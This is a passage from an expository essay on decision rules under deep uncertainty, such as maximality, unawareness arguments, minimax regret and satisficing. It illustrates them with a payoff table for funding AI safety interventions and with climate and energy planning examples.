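A wide credible set is a natural way to represent this condition, but combining it with maximality has drastic results. If no project beats another under every credible assignment of probabilities, the rule permits all of them. Mogensen (2019) argues in *Maximal cluelessness* that this rule, together with the importance and obscurity of indirect effects, is in tension with many of the priority rankings proposed by effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.

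### The argument from unawareness

DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, develops the problem further. He argues that people are unaware of much that would determine the value of their actions. Some possibilities have not occurred to anyone. Others have occurred to people only in outline, so that a phrase like "misaligned AI takes over" covers futures of very different value. His argument has three premises:

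1. The normative premise. A person is justified in preferring action A to action B on impartial grounds, which count the effects on everyone however distant, only if they have reason to expect that an idealised version of themselves would give A the higher expected value. This idealised self could add up all the consequences.
2. The conceptual premise. If the person understands the consequences too coarsely, they have no reason to expect A's value to be higher than B's, lower, or equal. They should not invent an exact number, and they need not force themselves to make a best guess.
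3. The empirical premise. People's understanding of the total consequences of any two actions really is that coarse.

It follows that nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other on impartial grounds. The actions are incomparable, not equally good. Adding a small benefit to one of two equally good projects would make it the better one, but two incomparable projects would still be incomparable after the same addition.

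*Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) replaces ordinary expected value with "unawareness-inclusive expected value". A person evaluates each action under every plausible way of assigning exact values to vaguely understood outcomes, and suspends judgement between two actions if neither is better under all of these assignments. This resembles maximality, except that payoffs vary as well as probabilities.

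Even audits can fail such a test. Suppose a funder adds a fourth scenario for everything nobody has thought of, gives it a 5% chance, and thinks the payoff of audits there could be anything from −100 to 100. The expected value of audits then ranges from 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 100 = −2.15 to 7.85. Audits would pass only if their payoff in the fourth scenario were certain to stay above −57.

The argument needs more than the bare possibility of a bad enough fourth scenario, because a sceptic could use that to reject any project. DiGiovanni offers two reasons to expect that people have missed important considerations. First, people trying to improve the long-run future have repeatedly discovered facts or arguments that reversed the apparent value of a project. Someone who had never heard of the alignment problem, for example, might want to speed up superintelligent AI so that it could prevent other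 disasters. Second, the ideas people happen to have are a biased sample. They may notice a hypothesis because it is interesting, and they don't know which way this biases their conclusions.

He applies the argument to AI control, research on keeping AI systems from doing serious damage even if they are misaligned. The intended effect looks good, but control research might also speed up AI development, make companies complacent, or attract people who would have reduced the danger more by doing something else. Even if it prevents AI systems from taking power, its value depends on whether the people who keep power would shape the future better than the AI systems would, which he thinks is harder to judge than it seems.

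Aiming at an outcome that really is better and making that outcome more likely are separate difficulties for a project. A funder who cares only about preventing a catastrophe in the next few decades can set aside most of the first difficulty, but not the second, because nobody has experience steering superintelligent systems.

### Six appeals to robustness

DiGiovanni argues that the usual ways of choosing "robust" projects do not avoid the problem. The simplest is to assume that unknown effects cancel out, because nobody knows whether they are good or bad. He replies that not knowing this is different from knowing that the good and bad effects balance. If someone assumes perfect balance and then discovers a new danger in a project, the discovery should also change their view of what else they may have missed. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the reasons for optimism and pessimism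 still balanced exactly.

A related approach treats the known considerations as a fair sample of all of them. If the known effects of audits are mostly good, then the unknown ones probably are too. But the sample may not be fair, because people are biased in which hypotheses they come up with. The direction of this bias is unclear, and he thinks that assuming it is zero would be arbitrary for the same reason as assuming that the unknown effects balance out.

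Others argue from history that peace, wisdom and cooperative institutions are perhaps safe goals today. An altruist in 1800 could not have foreseen much about the present, but could have guessed that these would help. DiGiovanni accepts this as weak evidence. Peace helped people over the past two centuries through familiar social and economic processes, which may not determine the value of a future with superintelligent AI and space colonisation.

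Some people prefer projects with a short and direct case, because a long chain of reasoning has more steps that could be wrong and so is less likely to be correct. But there are a vast number of long chains, and their combined effect could still outweigh the direct effect unless there is some reason to think that they cancel out.

Another approach is to concentrate on events that could soon lock in the course of the future, such as extinction or a permanent seizure of power. These events are near enough to foresee, and their effects would last. He considers this one of the strongest approaches in theory, but objects that people picture the resulting futures too vaguely to rank them, and that trying to prevent one such event can make another more likely.

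The last approach is to build capacity by saving money, doing research or gaining influence, so that wiser successors can decide. Magnus Vinding defends a version of this in the discussion of his essay *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (2026). He argues that unawareness favours building capacity, because much of its value lies in being able to act on considerations that nobody has discovered yet. DiGiovanni answers that this doesn't help if side effects dominate. For example, money saved for later does not go to urgent projects, and a larger movement may draw attention to dangerous technology.

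His case is more persuasive against claims that a project will certainly do good than against claims that it probably will. All six approaches supply some evidence, and he largely accepts this. He and his critics disagree about whether weak evidence can justify a choice when much larger effects remain unclear. The answer depends partly on the decision rule.

### Objections to the maximality rule

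In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, held a competition for critiques of the unawareness argument. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that it attracted 76 essays. The three judges, who included the argument's author, gave prizes to three essays but withheld an additional prize of up to $50,000 because no entry had significantly changed their minds.

According to Aldred and Tremlett, part of Elliott Thornley's first-prize essay concerns options that are not the best under any probability assignment in the credible set. For any such option, under standard assumptions, some lottery over the other options has a higher expected value under every assignment in the set. Audits are an example in the payoff table, because they are never the best of the four interventions, whatever the probabilities. A lottery with a 60% chance of funding safeguards and a 40%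 chance of funding readiness to halt has expected payoffs of 4.2, 4.2 and 4.8 in the three scenarios, while audits score 3 in each. Splitting the budget 60/40 would give the same results if payoffs rose in proportion to spending. If the lottery is available, maximality rules out audits, even though they have the best worst case of the four.

Thornley concludes that some impartial preferences are justified after all, and suggests choosing an option that is uniquely best under at least one credible assignment of probabilities. Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, called the argument neat but the support thin, because an option can be best under one assignment and terrible under another. For example, training methods would qualify because they are uniquely best under one assignment in the credible set, but they are also the only intervention whose expected value can fall below zero.

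Other entrants objected that maximality uses too little information. *A Note Against the Maximality Rule* (2026) considers someone who puts the probability that an AI pause would reduce existential risk between 0.45 and 0.65. Most of that range favours a pause, but maximality's verdict depends only on the two ends. Because a pause looks bad at 0.45 and good at 0.65, maximality permits supporting it, opposing it or doing neither.

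The note suggests that a defender could restate maximality as a principle of caution, and choose an action only if its worst credible case is better than the best case for every alternative, but this rule is much stricter than maximality. An improved version of safeguards that adds 1 to the payoff in every scenario would beat the original under every probability assignment, so maximality rejects the original. But the improved version's lowest expected value is 3.6, which is below the original's highest of 6.65, so the cautious principle does not allow choosing it.

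Vinding also objects that the verdict changes abruptly when a single member of the set disagrees with the rest. The boundary of the set is vague, so an arbitrary decision to include one extreme assignment could turn a clear preference into no preference. He proposes degrees of justification instead. One of his examples takes the midpoint of each option's range of expected values, and divides the difference between two midpoints by the average width of the two ranges. On the figures above, this gives safeguards an advantage of 0.80 over audits but only 0.09 over readiness to halt.

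A commenter on Vinding's essay replied that midpoints are meaningless if no assignment in the set is more credible than another. Clifton objected that adding the same background consequences to both options can reverse their order. In Vinding's own example, A is worth 1, −1, −1 and −1 under four assignments, and B is worth 0, 0, 0 and −2. A's range runs from −1 to 1 and B's from −2 to 0, so A has the higher midpoint and ranks higher. Adding a background worth −1, −1, 1 and 1 to both options swaps the two ranges, so B then ranks higher. Vinding thinks this might be acceptable, given how much he dislikes the verdicts of maximality. DiGiovanni mainly worries that the midpoints would be as hard to estimate as everything else.

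*A simple impossibility result about rational decisionmaking under unawareness* (2026) casts doubt on every rule of this kind. Suppose there are two buttons and two credible probability assignments. Under one assignment, button A certainly produces some good event and button B certainly doesn't. Under the other, the buttons' effects are reversed. If the labels don't matter, a rational agent should press each button with probability 50%, which gives the event a 50% chance under both assignments. Now suppose the agent could hand the decision to someone who presses A with probability 75%, so that the event has a 75% chance under the first assignment and 25% under the second. An agent satisfied with its own way of choosing should refuse, and so prefers 50/50 to 75/25.

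The essay then adds a coin toss. On tails, the buttons do nothing, and the event happens under the first assignment but not under the second. The agent's usual method now yields 75/25, while handing the decision to someone who always presses B yields 50/50. Given its earlier preference, the agent should hand over the decision, but given its satisfaction with its own method, it should refuse. A defender of maximality can avoid this conflict by saying that both choices are permissible, but must then give up the principle that a rational agent must always favour its own way of choosing.

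### Living with unawareness

A different response is to ignore unawareness for practical reasons. One shortlisted entrant imagines a box of 100 balls, each red or blue, from which someone has drawn 99 red ones. A gambler who began by giving every arrangement of colours the same probability would still give the last ball a 50% chance of being red, while one who began by favouring simple patterns would give it more than 99%. The entrant argues that the gambler may favour simple patterns because they make learning possible, even without proof that they are more likely to be true. Altruists may likewise start by assuming that their choices usually make a modest difference. They would then change their estimates a lot in response to solid evidence, such as a trial of malaria nets, but hardly at all in response to speculation about vast effects. Statisticians do something similar to stop a model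 from fitting random noise.

DiGiovanni answers appeals to heuristics by asking why anyone should think the heuristic tracks the total consequences. A heuristic can make decisions possible without tracking them, so its usefulness for deciding is not evidence that it does. The proposal would also offer AI safety funders limited reassurance, because the case for audits, like the case for most such work, depends on uncertain estimates of very large effects, which the modest starting assumption discounts.

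The empirical premise also leaves unclear when a best guess can be trusted. Another shortlisted entrant starts with a button that would certainly kill everyone, a case almost anyone would feel able to judge. The cases then become gradually more realistic, moving from stopping a hostile superintelligence to ordinary advocacy about nuclear weapons and then to general community building for AI safety. Side effects grow as the cases become more realistic. For instance, a civilisation that survived an attempt to destroy it might become more careful, so preventing the attempt could have a downside. At some point a best guess stops being trustworthy. The entrant doesn't know where that point is, but asks why every choice people really face must lie beyond it.

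DiGiovanni says we should suspend judgement when a comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in missing details. He trusts intuition where people understand the mechanisms deeply and have a record of success in similar cases, as when someone picks a gift for an old friend. By this standard, a funder can probably judge whether audits will find careless mistakes, but not whether they will improve the next thousand years. The boundary is vague, but some cases can still fall clearly on either side.

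A third shortlisted entrant treats unawareness as a lack of time to think, and tries to estimate how often further thought would reverse a conclusion. Let *v* be the current estimate of how much better one action is than another, and *R* the total squared change that a person expects from further reflection. If they cannot predict the direction of the changes, a standard result called Cantelli's inequality limits the chance that the final estimate will have the opposite sign:

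chance of reversal ≤ 1 / (1 + *v*²/*R*).

If *v* is 3, the chance is at most 10% when *R* is 1 and at most 50% when *R* is 9. A person can estimate *R* from how much their view has changed so far. Similarly, a chess program searches longer when the best move it has found keeps changing.

The estimate depends on the assumption that people tend to think of the most important considerations first. DiGiovanni's point about biased samples counts against this assumption, and the entrant concedes that the method covers only the consequences of what a person already knows or believes. Also, chess programmers can check their stopping rules against the results of games, but nobody can observe how a grant affects the far future.

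The second-prize essay on "bracketing" suggests setting aside effects we can't judge. In the essay's version, as Aldred and Tremlett describe it, we prefer an act that is better for someone and worse for no one, and people whose prospects are unclear don't count against it. The judges admired the essay but doubted that the approach would settle many real choices. For example, a donation to a malaria charity seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others.

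What a person should fund depends on which premise they reject. DiGiovanni says that someone who accepts bracketing should arguably turn to causes with nearer and clearer benefits. Someone who insists on best guesses should account for as many speculative effects as possible. Someone who accepts his whole argument can still act on reasons other than the total good, such as honesty or compassion.

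## Low regret

A funder who cannot defend even a range of probabilities for the scenarios may still want to avoid a choice that turns out to be a serious mistake. An intervention is robust in this sense if no other choice would have been much better, whichever scenario occurs.

Regret measures how much better another choice would have been. In scenario *s*, the regret of option *a* is

*R*(*a*, *s*) = *B*(*s*) − *v*(*a*, *s*),

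where *B*(*s*) is the highest payoff that any available option has in that scenario. Regret is zero if *a* is the best option there, and it is never negative. The minimax regret rule takes each option's largest regret over all the scenarios and picks the option for which that figure is smallest.

The statistician L. J. Savage proposed the rule in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951). Abraham Wald had already suggested choosing the act whose worst outcome is least bad. Savage's version compares each outcome with the best one attainable in the same circumstances. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972, first published in 1954) calls the gap between them "loss". Savage thought the word "regret" was "charged with emotion" and might suggest that people always find out how large the gap was. A funder of AI safety work may never learn whether a different grant would have done more good,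 but the grant still has a regret in the technical sense.

In the payoff table, the best payoffs are 9 if alignment is easy, 10 in the middle scenario and 12 if alignment is hard. An option's regret in each scenario is the best payoff for that scenario minus the option's own payoff.

| Option | Easy | Middle | Hard | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Alignment training methods | 7 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
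| Readiness to halt development | 12 | 7 | 0 | 12 |
| Safeguards against seizure of power | 0 | 5 | 12 | 12 |
| Outside audits | 6 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Doing nothing | 9 | 10 | 12 | 12 |

Minimax regret selects outside audits, although they are not the best choice in any scenario. They are never more than 9 short of the best, while each of the other three interventions is at least 12 short in one scenario.

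Safeguards and doing nothing both have a largest regret of 12, even though safeguards are better in two scenarios and no worse in the third. They tie because the rule counts only each option's largest regret. Savage therefore also requires that people never choose an option that another one dominates. This doesn't change the winner here, but it would matter if audits were not available.

### "No-regret" measures

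Policy documents often call a measure "no-regret" or "no-regrets", usually in a different sense from "low regret". In climate policy, the term means a measure whose side benefits, such as lower energy bills and cleaner air, cover its cost even if we ignore its effect on the climate. Such a measure is worth taking whether or not climate change turns out to be severe.

A no-regret measure is one that beats doing nothing in every scenario, which is much closer to dominance than to minimax regret. Audits would qualify because they add 3 in every scenario. But their technical regret is 6, 7 or 9, depending on the scenario, because a different project would have added that much more.

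### Why planners use the rule

*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) discusses why minimax regret is popular for infrastructure decisions. A British energy planner might need to know whether homes in 2040 will burn hydrogen or use electric heat pumps, and has no reasonable way to put a probability on either. Minimax regret doesn't require probabilities. It also gives public bodies a clear procedure, which they need because their decisions can be worth a lot of money to particular firms and they don't want to be suspected of favouritism.

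The rule is also unaffected by scenarios in which the choice makes no difference. Suppose we add a scenario to the payoff table in which catastrophe is almost certain whatever anyone does. The future is worth 1 if the funder supports training methods and 0 otherwise, and both values are far lower than in any other scenario. Under Wald's worst-case rule, applied to the value of the future, the funder would choose training methods because of that one point. Under minimax regret, the funder would still choose audits, because no choice has a regret of more than 1 in the new scenario.

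Regret doesn't depend on the baseline, because adding the same amount to every option's payoff in a scenario leaves the gaps between them unchanged. If one funder compares projects with doing nothing and another compares them with training methods, they will calculate the same regrets as long as they have the same list of options.

Savage's main objection to the worst-case rule was that it can make evidence useless. He imagines someone who suspects that a ladder is defective. Replacing it costs 1. Using it is worth 1 if it is sound and −10 if it is defective. Under the worst-case rule, the person should replace the ladder. Now suppose a free test gives the wrong answer 5% of the time. If the ladder is defective, relying on the test gives an average outcome of −1.45, which is worse than the −1 from replacing the ladder, so under the worst-case rule the person should ignore the test. Under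 minimax regret, they should use the test. Replacing the ladder without a test has a regret of 2 if the ladder was sound, while relying on the test has an average regret of 0.45 if the ladder is defective and 0.1 if it is sound.

Anderson and Zachary compared the worst-case rule with minimax regret by simulation. Each problem had three options and two equally likely scenarios, with all six losses drawn at random between 0 and 1. The average loss was 0.3429 under the worst-case rule and 0.3286 under minimax regret. The lowest achievable average is 0.325, which comes from always picking the option with the lowest average loss across the two scenarios. Minimax regret came close to this without using the probabilities. The result may not extend to AI safety, however, because nobody has reason to think that the scenarios there are equally likely or that the losses are random.

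### When a small regret is persuasive

Savage did not think minimax regret was always reasonable. His example is an even-money bet, offered in the early 1950s, that the internal combustion engine would be obsolete in American cars by 1970. Someone who takes the bet and loses regrets the stake, and someone who refuses a bet they would have won regrets the same amount. If people are allowed to choose at random, under the rule they should toss a coin, although Savage expected his readers to see a bet against obsolescence as a very sound investment. The rule does not use probabilities, which is a weakness when people know something about them.

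Savage found the minimax regret rule more acceptable when the largest regret of the option it recommends is small compared with what the alternatives put at risk. If a friend with inside information urged a different choice, Savage could respect the information and still answer that his own choice would fall short of the best option by at most a small, known amount, while the friend's could fall short by many times that. He thought this situation was fairly common in statistics, because a cheap observation can greatly reduce the largest regret when a lot is at stake.

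The payoff table doesn't meet this condition. The largest regret for audits is 9, compared with 12 for safeguards and for readiness to halt, and no payoff in the table is higher than 12. A funder who was fairly confident that alignment is easy would have little reason to give up 6 in that case to reduce the largest possible regret by 3. By his 1971 preface to the later edition, Savage was listing minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

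### Options nobody chooses

The best-known objection to minimax regret is that adding an option nobody would pick can still change the choice. Suppose a funder also considers an immediate, forced worldwide halt to AI development, with payoffs of −30, −20 and 20. The best payoff in the hard scenario rises from 12 to 20, so every other option's regret there rises by 8.

| Option | Easy | Middle | Hard | Largest regret |
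|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Alignment training methods | 7 | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| Readiness to halt development | 12 | 7 | 8 | 12 |
| Safeguards against seizure of power | 0 | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| Outside audits | 6 | 7 | 17 | 17 |
| Forced worldwide halt | 39 | 30 | 0 | 39 |

The forced halt has by far the largest regret, so the rule excludes it. But adding it as an option changes the choice from audits to readiness to halt, even though each of those projects does as much good as before. This happens whenever the forced halt would be worth more than 15 in the hard scenario.

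Audits have the smallest maximum regret when all four interventions are available, yet they do not beat any of the other three in a pairwise comparison. When the only options are audits and safeguards, the maximum regret is 6 for audits and 3 for safeguards. With only audits and readiness to halt, it is 9 for audits and 6 for readiness to halt. Audits and training methods tie at 7. Safeguards do well against audits alone because neither achieves much in the hard scenario, but adding readiness to halt raises the regret of safeguards in that scenario to 12.

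Anderson and Zachary show that someone could exploit this by proposing an extra option. If an option is the outright best in at least one scenario, a suitable extra option will make it the minimax regret choice. For example, a supporter of training methods could propose a project with payoffs of −10, 25 and −10. The largest regret for training methods would stay at 16, while every other option would have a largest regret of at least 20. The risk is greatest when the people who propose projects also stand to receive the money. In another example from Anderson and Zachary, a planner funds both X and Y when they are the only candidates, but funds only Y when a third project is added, even though the third project gets nothing.

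They also prove that this problem is hard to avoid. Their proof covers any rule that ranks three or more options by a continuous function of their regrets and never ranks an option higher because one of its regrets has increased. If changes to one option never affect how such a rule ranks the others, the rule must be equivalent to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities.

The proof relies on the fact that improving the best option in a scenario adds the same amount to the regret of every other option there. If no such addition changes the ranking, the ranking must depend on a weighted sum of the regrets, and the weights act as probabilities. Minimising expected regret is the same as maximising expected payoff, because *B*(*s*) does not depend on which option the funder chooses. With equal probabilities, for example, safeguards have both the lowest average regret in the original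 table, about 5.7, and the highest average payoff. A funder using regrets must therefore either use probabilities or let options that nobody picks influence the ranking.

Planners can partly remedy this by comparing each option with the median payoff in a scenario instead of the best one. Anderson and Zachary suggest this for planners who worry about manipulation, since a single extreme option affects the median less than the maximum. In the payoff table, the median version of the rule selects audits whether or not the forced halt is among the options.

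### In defence of regret

Defenders of minimax regret reply that unchosen options are sometimes relevant. *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye, 2011) connects the effect of these options to ambiguity, the lack of definite probabilities. A person who maximises expected value never needs to look at the options they reject, but someone without probabilities might reasonably use them to judge how much is at stake in each scenario.

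Anderson and Zachary summarise a set of eight axioms from the same work that together imply minimax regret. Two of them limit the influence of unchosen options:

- If every option has a certain outcome, the same in all scenarios, adding another option cannot change the choice unless the new option is itself chosen.
- The same is true of adding an option that never improves on the best existing one in any scenario.

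The second axiom prevents many attempts at manipulation. A funder can add any number of poorly designed audits to the table without affecting the choice, because none of them would be the best option in any scenario. Adding the forced halt does affect the choice, because it would be the best option if alignment is hard. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) builds a newer version of the rule on this axiom.

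Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, argues that ignoring unchosen options is not valuable in itself, and that letting them affect a choice matters only if it makes someone worse off. Minimax regret does not lead people to choose a dominated option this way, so he sees no reason to reject the rule on these grounds. He also points out that an option whose largest regret is small is close to the best in every possible state of the world.

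Manski's argument is a stronger defense against the charge that the rule is irrational than against the worry about manipulation, because a choice can be undominated and still depend on who drew up the list. Funders could reduce this problem by listing only options they could choose. A private foundation cannot order a worldwide halt, so it has no reason to count the benefits of one as something it gave up. A group of governments could perhaps order one, and so might choose a different project from the foundation even if the two agreed about every payoff.

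### The effect of stakes

Minimax regret requires people to compare amounts of value across scenarios, even though it doesn't use probabilities. Suppose the easy scenario leads to a much better future than the original table assumed, so a successful project can protect more value and a bad one can do more damage. If we triple every payoff in that scenario, the regrets change as follows.

| Intervention | Easy | Middle | Hard | Largest regret |
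|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Alignment training methods | 21 | 0 | 16 | 21 |
| Readiness to halt development | 36 | 7 | 0 | 36 |
| Safeguards against seizure of power | 0 | 5 | 12 | 12 |
| Outside audits | 18 | 7 | 9 | 18 |

The choice moves from audits to safeguards, though the interventions rank the same within each scenario as before. More than a doubling would be enough to change the choice.

When people maximise expected value, tripling all the payoffs in a scenario affects the ranking in the same way as tripling that scenario's weight relative to the others. Unlike funders who use dominance, those who adopt minimax regret to avoid arguing about probabilities may therefore end up arguing about stakes, with similar effects on what they fund.

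### How few scenarios decide the result

The minimax regret choice may also depend on only a few of the scenarios. Anderson and Zachary consider decisions that set *n* quantities, such as the funding for each of *n* projects. They assume that the possible decisions form a convex set, meaning any blend of two possible decisions is also possible. Under some further conditions on the costs, at most *n* + 1 scenarios determine that choice, however many the planner has studied.

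Their main example is a 2015 report on how much electricity generating capacity Great Britain should secure for the winter of 2019–20. The report considered five main scenarios and fourteen variations, and used minimax regret to arrive at 47.8 gigawatts. Since there was only one quantity to set, the two most extreme of the nineteen scenarios, both variations, determined the answer. Changing the other seventeen would have made no difference unless one of them had become more extreme than those two. In 2021, an expert panel appointed by the government raised concerns about how extreme the deciding scenarios were.

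The limit of *n* + 1 doesn't apply to a choice from a short list of separate projects, and Anderson and Zachary give a case with three projects in which all five scenarios matter. In the payoff table, however, the extreme scenarios are enough, because audits still rank first if we delete the middle one. The ranking also depends on how we divide the hard scenario. If we split it, as before, by whether there are warning signs, and keep the other payoffs the same, audits are worth −2 when there are no warning signs. Their largest regret then rises to 14, and they rank below both safeguards and readiness to halt.

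Anderson and Zachary conclude that the difficulty of choosing extreme scenarios largely replaces the difficulty of choosing probabilities. They suggest grouping extreme scenarios around more central ones and requiring each extreme to be less likely than its central scenario. This lets more scenarios influence the result, but the planner has to make at least some judgements about probability.

### A climate example

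*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (Rennels, Errickson and colleagues, 2026) applies minimax regret to a much larger problem. Economists study climate policy with models that combine projections of population and economic growth, a model of the climate, the cost of cutting emissions, and the damage from warming. Experts disagree about every part. Rennels and colleagues combined five sets of projections, two climate models, two cost models and five damage models to make 100 model structures. They worked out the best emissions policy for each structure, tested all 100 policies in all 100 structures, and ranked the policies by their largest regret.

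The winning policy eliminates net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. Peak warming under this policy averages 2.2°C above pre-industrial levels across the structures and never exceeds 2.6°C. With some other policies, it reaches 5°C in certain structures. Rennels and colleagues also calculated the policy that maximises average welfare when every structure is equally likely, and it reaches zero emissions nearly thirty years later.

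They trace the result to an imbalance in the regrets. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon more than the best amount causes roughly four times as much regret, on average, as emitting 500 billion tonnes too little, and the largest regret is about fifteen times as high. The worst cases come mainly from models in which warming permanently slows economic growth. A funder who tripled the payoffs in the easy scenario would see the same effect on a smaller scale, because the scenarios where the most can be lost have the most influence on the choice.

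The main result held at a higher discount rate, which gives less weight to the future. But the analysis leaves out climate tipping points and assumes that governments never revise their initial policy as they learn more.

It is also unclear how much of the thirty-year difference is due to aversion to regret, because at least part of it may come from the list of candidate policies. When Rennels and colleagues ranked the same 100 policies by average regret instead of largest regret, the winner also reached zero emissions in 2050. Minimising average regret is mathematically the same as maximising average welfare, which was the aim of the much slower policy. But the slower policy was not one of the 100 candidates, each of which was designed for a single model structure.

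## Good enough in most scenarios, and why the measures disagree

A funder may not need a project that is the best in any scenario, as long as it does enough good in most of them. Choosing this way is called satisficing: setting a threshold and looking for options that reach it. The economist Herbert Simon pointed out in 1956 that people often look for a choice that meets their requirements rather than the best one (recounted in McPhail, Maier and colleagues, *Robustness Metrics*, 2018).

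### Counting scenarios

The best-known satisficing measure is Starr's domain criterion, which dates from the early 1960s. It measures how much of the space of possible futures an option handles acceptably. For a list of *n* scenarios and a threshold *t*, analysts usually simplify this to a fraction:

*D*(*a*) = (number of scenarios *s* in which *v*(*a*, *s*) ≥ *t*) / *n*.

The option with the highest fraction is the most robust. The next table shows how many of the three scenarios each option passes at several thresholds.

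| Option | *t* = 0 | *t* = 2 | *t* = 4 | *t* = 8 | *t* = 11 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Alignment training methods | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Readiness to halt development | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Safeguards against seizure of power | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Outside audits | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Doing nothing | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 2, audits pass in all three scenarios and every other intervention passes in two. At a threshold of 4, audits pass in none and safeguards lead with two. Audits score 3 in every scenario, so raising the threshold above 3 moves them from first place to last.

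McPhail and colleagues associate a demanding threshold with strong risk aversion, but in this table the more demanding threshold favors the riskier intervention. A threshold of 3 selects audits, which have the best worst case, while a threshold of 11 selects readiness to halt, which has the highest single payoff but does harm if alignment is easy.

The count also doesn't reflect the size of a failure. If training methods lost 400 in the hard scenario instead of 4, they would still pass in two scenarios at a threshold of 2. The count can hide small differences too. At a threshold of 1, the full audits tie with the weaker design that scored 2, 1 and 1, although the full audits dominate it. A funder can fix both problems by discarding dominated options and adding a limit on losses. For example, if no payoff may fall below −1, only safeguards and audits remain of the four interventions.

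Satisficing has one clear advantage over minimax regret, in that adding the forced worldwide halt to the list doesn't change the number of scenarios in which audits reach a payoff of 2.

But the count depends on how we divide the scenarios. If we split the hard scenario into one with warning signs and one without, as before, audits and readiness to halt tie at a threshold of 2, each passing in three of the four scenarios.

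The fraction of scenarios an option passes equals its probability of passing if every scenario is equally likely. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, raise this as a challenge to robust satisficing, because deep uncertainty is supposed to rule out such probabilities, but they suggest the challenge may be answerable. They also ask why anyone should settle for "good enough" when they could choose the option that performs best on some measure of robustness. Part of their answer is an analogy with approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable and the candidate with the most votes wins. If each scenario is like a voter, a funder only has to decide which payoffs are acceptable in each one, and doesn't have to compare amounts of value between scenarios.

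Another satisficing measure comes from info-gap decision theory. The analyst starts from a reference scenario and finds how far conditions can move from it before the option falls below the threshold. McPhail and colleagues exclude this measure from their comparison because it tests an option only around an expected future. On Martin's ten-level scale, two funders who started at levels 3 and 8 could reach opposite conclusions about the same project, so they would first have to agree on how hard alignment is.

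### Robust Decision Making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed a method called Robust Decision Making around 2000. An analyst proposes a strategy, runs it through many simulated futures, looks for the conditions in which it fails, revises it and tests it again. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) presents the method as a way to improve decisions without improving predictions.

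Mogensen and Thorstad illustrate it with a 2000 study by Robalino and Lempert of whether governments should combine carbon taxes with subsidies for energy-efficient technology. Robalino and Lempert compared a tax, a subsidy and a combination of the two in a simulation where people with different preferences decide how much energy to use, and those decisions affect the economy and later choices. They used a single value for numbers the evidence had settled, such as the pre-industrial concentration of carbon dioxide, and varied the numbers for which it gave only a range.

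There were far too many combinations to test, so Robalino and Lempert used a search algorithm to find 1,611 that represented the whole space reasonably well. They then identified the five numbers that mattered most to the decision, varied those and held the rest at their averages. They calculated each policy's regret in each resulting scenario and found that the combined policy could beat the tax alone if people's preferences differed and if either the new technologies became much cheaper with scale or people learned about them through use. Finally, they searched the full space for counterexamples, which could prompt a new policy and another round of tests.

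A funder could imitate this procedure with the payoff table. Readiness to halt fails in the easy scenario. Suppose a revised version lets governments act only on specified evidence of danger, and scores 2, 3 and 6 instead of −3, 3 and 12. It then passes in every scenario at a threshold of 2. But if the 6 is an average of 12 when dangerous systems show warning signs and 0 when they don't, the funder would find in a second round of testing that the revised version fails in the latter case. The funder would then look for a trigger that doesn't rely on visible misbehaviour.

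Lempert and colleagues describe a robust strategy as one that performs reasonably well compared with the alternatives across many plausible futures. "Good enough" can therefore mean close to the best available option, which is a limit on regret. In the payoff table, only audits come within 9 of the best option in all three scenarios. If the limit is 6, safeguards meet it in two scenarios and each of the others meets it in one. A limit on regret also has the earlier problem that options nobody chooses can change the result. If the forced halt is added to the list and the limit is 9, each of the four original interventions meets it in two scenarios.

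The method doesn't always end in a single recommendation. As Mogensen and Thorstad note, its developers sometimes say it only reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs, which decision-makers then have to weigh.

### Three choices behind every measure

McPhail and colleagues show that an analyst makes three choices in constructing any of the common robustness measures:

- **What figures to use.** The analyst can keep each option's performance as it is, convert it into regret, or record only whether it reaches a threshold.
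- **Which scenarios to count.** The measure can use all of them, a selection, or only the worst or best.
- **How to combine the figures.** The analyst can average them, or measure how much they vary. A measure that uses only one scenario needs no such step.

Their list of eleven measures doesn't include dominance or the lowest expected value over a credible set of probabilities, but both fit the scheme.

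| Notion of robustness | Figures | Scenarios | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance over doing nothing | Whether the payoff is at least 0 | All | Must pass in all, and exceed 0 in at least one |
| Worst-case expected value | Payoffs | All that have some probability | Average, using the credible probabilities least favourable to the option |
| Minimax regret | Regrets | The one with the largest regret | None |
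| Satisficing | Whether the payoff reaches the threshold | All | Fraction passed |

Minimax regret and a rule that compares worst payoffs both select audits. If we average over all three scenarios instead, safeguards win whether we use regrets or payoffs. The choice here therefore depends much more on whether the funder counts every scenario or only the worst than on whether the funder cares about regret.

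McPhail and colleagues suggest matching the choices to the problem. A city must have enough water, so its planners can reasonably record whether each plan meets demand. If they worry about building expensive plants that nobody will need, regret is more suitable. Someone with a fixed budget for restoring streams may want the greatest ecological benefit. The worse the consequences of failure, the more weight planners should give to extreme scenarios.

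Two measures are more likely to rank options alike when the analyst made similar choices in constructing them, and when the same options do well across the scenarios. McPhail and colleagues say that all measures will rank two options alike if one beats the other in every scenario, but measures of variation can be exceptions. Safeguards dominate doing nothing, but doing nothing has the same payoff in every scenario, so a funder who valued only consistency would prefer it.

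### How often the measures agree

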